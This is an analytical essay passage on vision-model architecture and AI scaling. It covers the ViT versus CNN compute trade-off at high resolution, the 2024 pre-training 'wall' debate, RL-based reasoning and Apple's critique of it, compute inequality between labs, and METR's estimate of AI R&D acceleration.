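The article responds to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks (CNNs) who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. In an X post reproduced in *efficient real time image architecture*, LeCun wrote that he and his colleagues used ViTs but that these were "way too slow and inefficient to be practical" for processing high-resolution images and video in real time. He recommended convolutions for the early layers, where they gradually shrink the picture, and self-attention only for the later layers, where each vector represents an object.

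LeCun's worry follows from how a ViT's computation grows with picture size. If the model cuts a picture into n patches and represents each with a vector of d numbers, a standard layer uses about 12nd² multiplications to process the patches separately and about 2n²d to compare and mix them. The second figure divided by the first is n/(6d), so comparing and mixing takes a larger share of the computation as the picture grows. A CNN's computation grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. The table applies these formulas to a Base ViT, which has 16-pixel patches and d = 768, and gives the computation relative to that for a 224-by-224 picture.

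| Picture size (pixels) | Patches | Comparisons' share of ViT arithmetic | ViT cost | CNN cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 196 | 4% | 1× | 1× |
| 512 × 512 | 1,024 | 18% | 6× | 5× |
| 1024 × 1024 | 4,096 | 47% | 38× | 21× |
| 4096 × 2048 | 32,768 | 88% | 1,300× | 167× |

The ViT's compute has grown nearly twice as much as the CNN's at 1024 by 1024 pixels, and almost eight times as much at 4096 by 2048.

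These counts are only a rough guide to speed, because chips run some operations far more efficiently than others. Beyer therefore timed the networks and argued that ViTs are practical up to at least 1024 by 1024 pixels. In 2021 he had told the Stanford students that ViTs already slowed down much more than ResNets at 512 pixels. Software that computes attention more efficiently probably explains part of the difference.

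He also argued that most tasks don't need very high resolution, though he allowed for exceptions such as satellite and medical images. For text in photos, phone screens, diagrams and charts, he put the necessary size at 448 by 448 pixels. In one example, he squashed an unusually long chart from 800 by 1556 pixels to 512 by 512, about a fifth as many pixels, and judged it still readable. A reader pointed out that this chart needed more than the 448 pixels he had recommended.

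When readers discussed *The Speed of VITs and CNNs* on the forum Hacker News on 2 May 2025, several objected that Beyer's upper size, 1024 by 1024 pixels, is not high resolution. One used ConvNeXt, a modernised CNN, to classify 4096 by 2048 pixel images in which extremely fine details mattered, and said a ViT would never be practical for this. Another gave the example of outlining objects in 1920 by 1080 video at 60 frames a second. That leaves less than 17 milliseconds per frame, and each frame has about twice as many pixels as Beyer's upper size.

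A common workaround is to cut a large picture into tiles. Eight tiles of 1024 by 1024 cover a 4096-by-2048 picture, and by the formulas above a ViT would then need about 300 times as much compute as for a small picture, instead of 1,300 times. But the model can't compare things in different tiles, and a reader who had used tiling warned of errors along the borders. Larger patches also save compute but lose fine detail. On his homepage, Beyer describes FlexiViT, a model he co-created, as "many model sizes in one", because training with randomly varied patch sizes lets users choose the patch size later.

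Beyer's article is a good answer to the common belief that ViTs can handle only small images, but a weaker answer to LeCun, who had limited his claim to high-resolution input in real time. The reader with the 4096-by-2048 images also thought Beyer was unfair to call LeCun's comment a "knee-jerk reaction".

In light of later work, the choice between the two designs seems less stark than the exchange implies. AI Engineer (2026) describes how Hiera's designers started with a transformer that had many vision-specific parts and removed them one by one. They trained the model to reconstruct hidden patches, so it learned much of the structure those parts had supplied, and the simpler network ran faster. This fits Beyer's 2021 preference for models with fewer built-in assumptions.

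### The wall dispute of 2024

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, coined the phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022, according to The Obsolete Newsletter's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall*. The worry became mainstream in November 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, was improving less than the company had hoped, and Bloomberg published a similar story about Google's Gemini.

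Sutskever's comments carried particular weight because he had been one of the most influential believers in scaling. He told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued, according to Ramirez-Camara's *Reports of slowed progress continue, but Anthropic's CEO remains optimistic*. PC Gamer's *Open AI co-founder reckons AI training has hit a wall* quotes him as saying that the 2010s were "the age of scaling" and that the field was now back in an age of "wonder and discovery". But he also said that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". That December he went further, saying that "Pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end", a line that Understanding AI used as a heading.

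Altman replied on X that "there is no wall", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also stayed optimistic. Interconnects' *Scaling realities* argued that both sides were partly right, because scaling still worked technically while the average user was noticing less improvement. Ord later described the same gap between the fitted curve and practical value.

The nearest thing to a comment from Beyer is his Bluesky repost of the message mocking people who say that "scale is done". OpenAI had just previewed o3, about a week after Sutskever's December remark. Even if Beyer fully agreed with the message, he would not be contradicting Sutskever, who was talking about pre-training. Much of o3's improvement came from reinforcement learning and test-time compute, which could continue to scale even if pre-training was running out.

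### What happened to pre-training

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the trend, but according to Epoch AI, it used less compute than GPT-4.5. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, said that "pre-training isn't dead", and Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to need more pre-training than GPT-4.5.

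Google's release of Gemini 3 in November 2025 then shifted opinion. Tunguz (2025), a technology investor, took a post about the model by Google's Oriol Vinyals, together with Nvidia's earnings, as proof that the scaling laws still held. The earnings are poor evidence, since they show how much companies spend on chips, not how much their models improve. A strong new model is better evidence, but a better training method could also explain its strength.

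Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than a tenth of what the old trend implied for GPT-5. Forecasts of ever larger training runs were wrong for these models, as were fears that progress would stall without such runs.

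Kaplan's account supports what Beyer and his co-authors repeatedly found in papers from 2021 to 2025, that a better recipe could substitute for more data or a larger model. It is also compatible with Beyer's summary that ViTs scale very well, since a scaling curve can hold while developers find more efficient ways to improve models.

At Stanford, Beyer predicted that the supply of data would keep growing. The wall dispute counts against that prediction, at least for text. By late 2024, according to PC Gamer, the common view was that every lab had access to much the same online material and that more raw data no longer gave anyone an edge. But Beyer had been talking about pictures, and he did not say how much each additional picture would improve a model.

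### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

In his one-line summary of a paper he calls "RL-tuning", Beyer writes that a short period of reinforcement learning "significantly improves" modern vision models. Ordinary training teaches a model to copy labelled examples, such as boxes that people have drawn around objects. This doesn't always match what users care about, such as whether the model finds every object once. Reinforcement learning can reward the model directly for what users care about.

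Developers train reasoning models with this same basic method, but Beyer's summary describes a brief finishing step after pre-training. It doesn't show what happens when developers use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, or when a model writes pages of reasoning before it answers.

Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* questioned how much such reasoning can help a model. Apple's researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing difficulty. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Willison quotes the main findings: accuracy collapsed completely beyond a certain complexity, and the models' reasoning effort rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell, although they had room to continue. If this were generally true, allowing a model more test-time compute would not help with the hardest problems, because the model would not use it.

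Willison considered the paper a more thorough version of the many trick questions that expose failings in language models. One of its puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, shows why the result is hard to generalise. Moving a stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127 moves and ten need 1,023. Adding disks makes the solution longer without changing the rule for each move. A model may therefore fail because it stops before finishing a long, tedious answer, and that failure is weak evidence of how it would handle a difficult problem with a short answer.

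Meta, which Beyer joined in 2025, claims steady returns from scaling pre-training, reinforcement learning and test-time reasoning. Its *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presents the first model from its superintelligence lab and does not mention Beyer, so it is evidence only of his employer's position. Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and concluded that its new pre-training recipe matched its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. In reinforcement learning, it reports that success on training problems rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training steps. Each tenfold increase in steps therefore added about the same number of points, and each additional point took more steps than the last. Accuracy also rose on tasks outside the training set. To shorten test-time reasoning, Meta penalised long thinking during training.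 On some tests the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer words, and then improved further by lengthening its answers again. Meta also runs several agents in parallel, which uses more compute without making the user wait much longer. All these results are Meta's claims about its own product.

### Who can afford the research

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* calls companies with far less compute than the leaders "compute-poor". It reports that in a single year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A compute-poor lab can't run as many experiments, train models as large or serve as many users, so it must use the compute it has more efficiently.

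Beyer has long worked on such efficiencies, although at one of the richest companies in the field. One of his favourites is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. He writes that it "works like magic" if the training is extremely long and both models see exactly the same version of each picture. His team used it to get a ResNet-50 to 83% accuracy on ImageNet, which he calls the best result ever for that network. The finished model takes little compute to run, but making it requires training the large model and then doing the long distillation run. Outsiders benefit most when a rich lab publishes the result, as Google did with SigLIP.

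Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though his figures show that leading models need less training compute than people assumed. The final training run uses only part of the compute needed to develop a model, because researchers try many ideas before they find a recipe that works. A lab with a tenth of the compute can test far fewer ideas, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean that small labs can now catch up.

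### The pace of progress

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) put progress on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

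Beyer is not known to have made a forecast comparable to METR's estimate. The closest is a hope he expressed at Stanford, that there would be a teachable household robot by the time his son had grown up. Faster progress on well-specified tasks may bring that closer, but kitchen tasks are rarely well specified, and METR's estimate does not cover robots.
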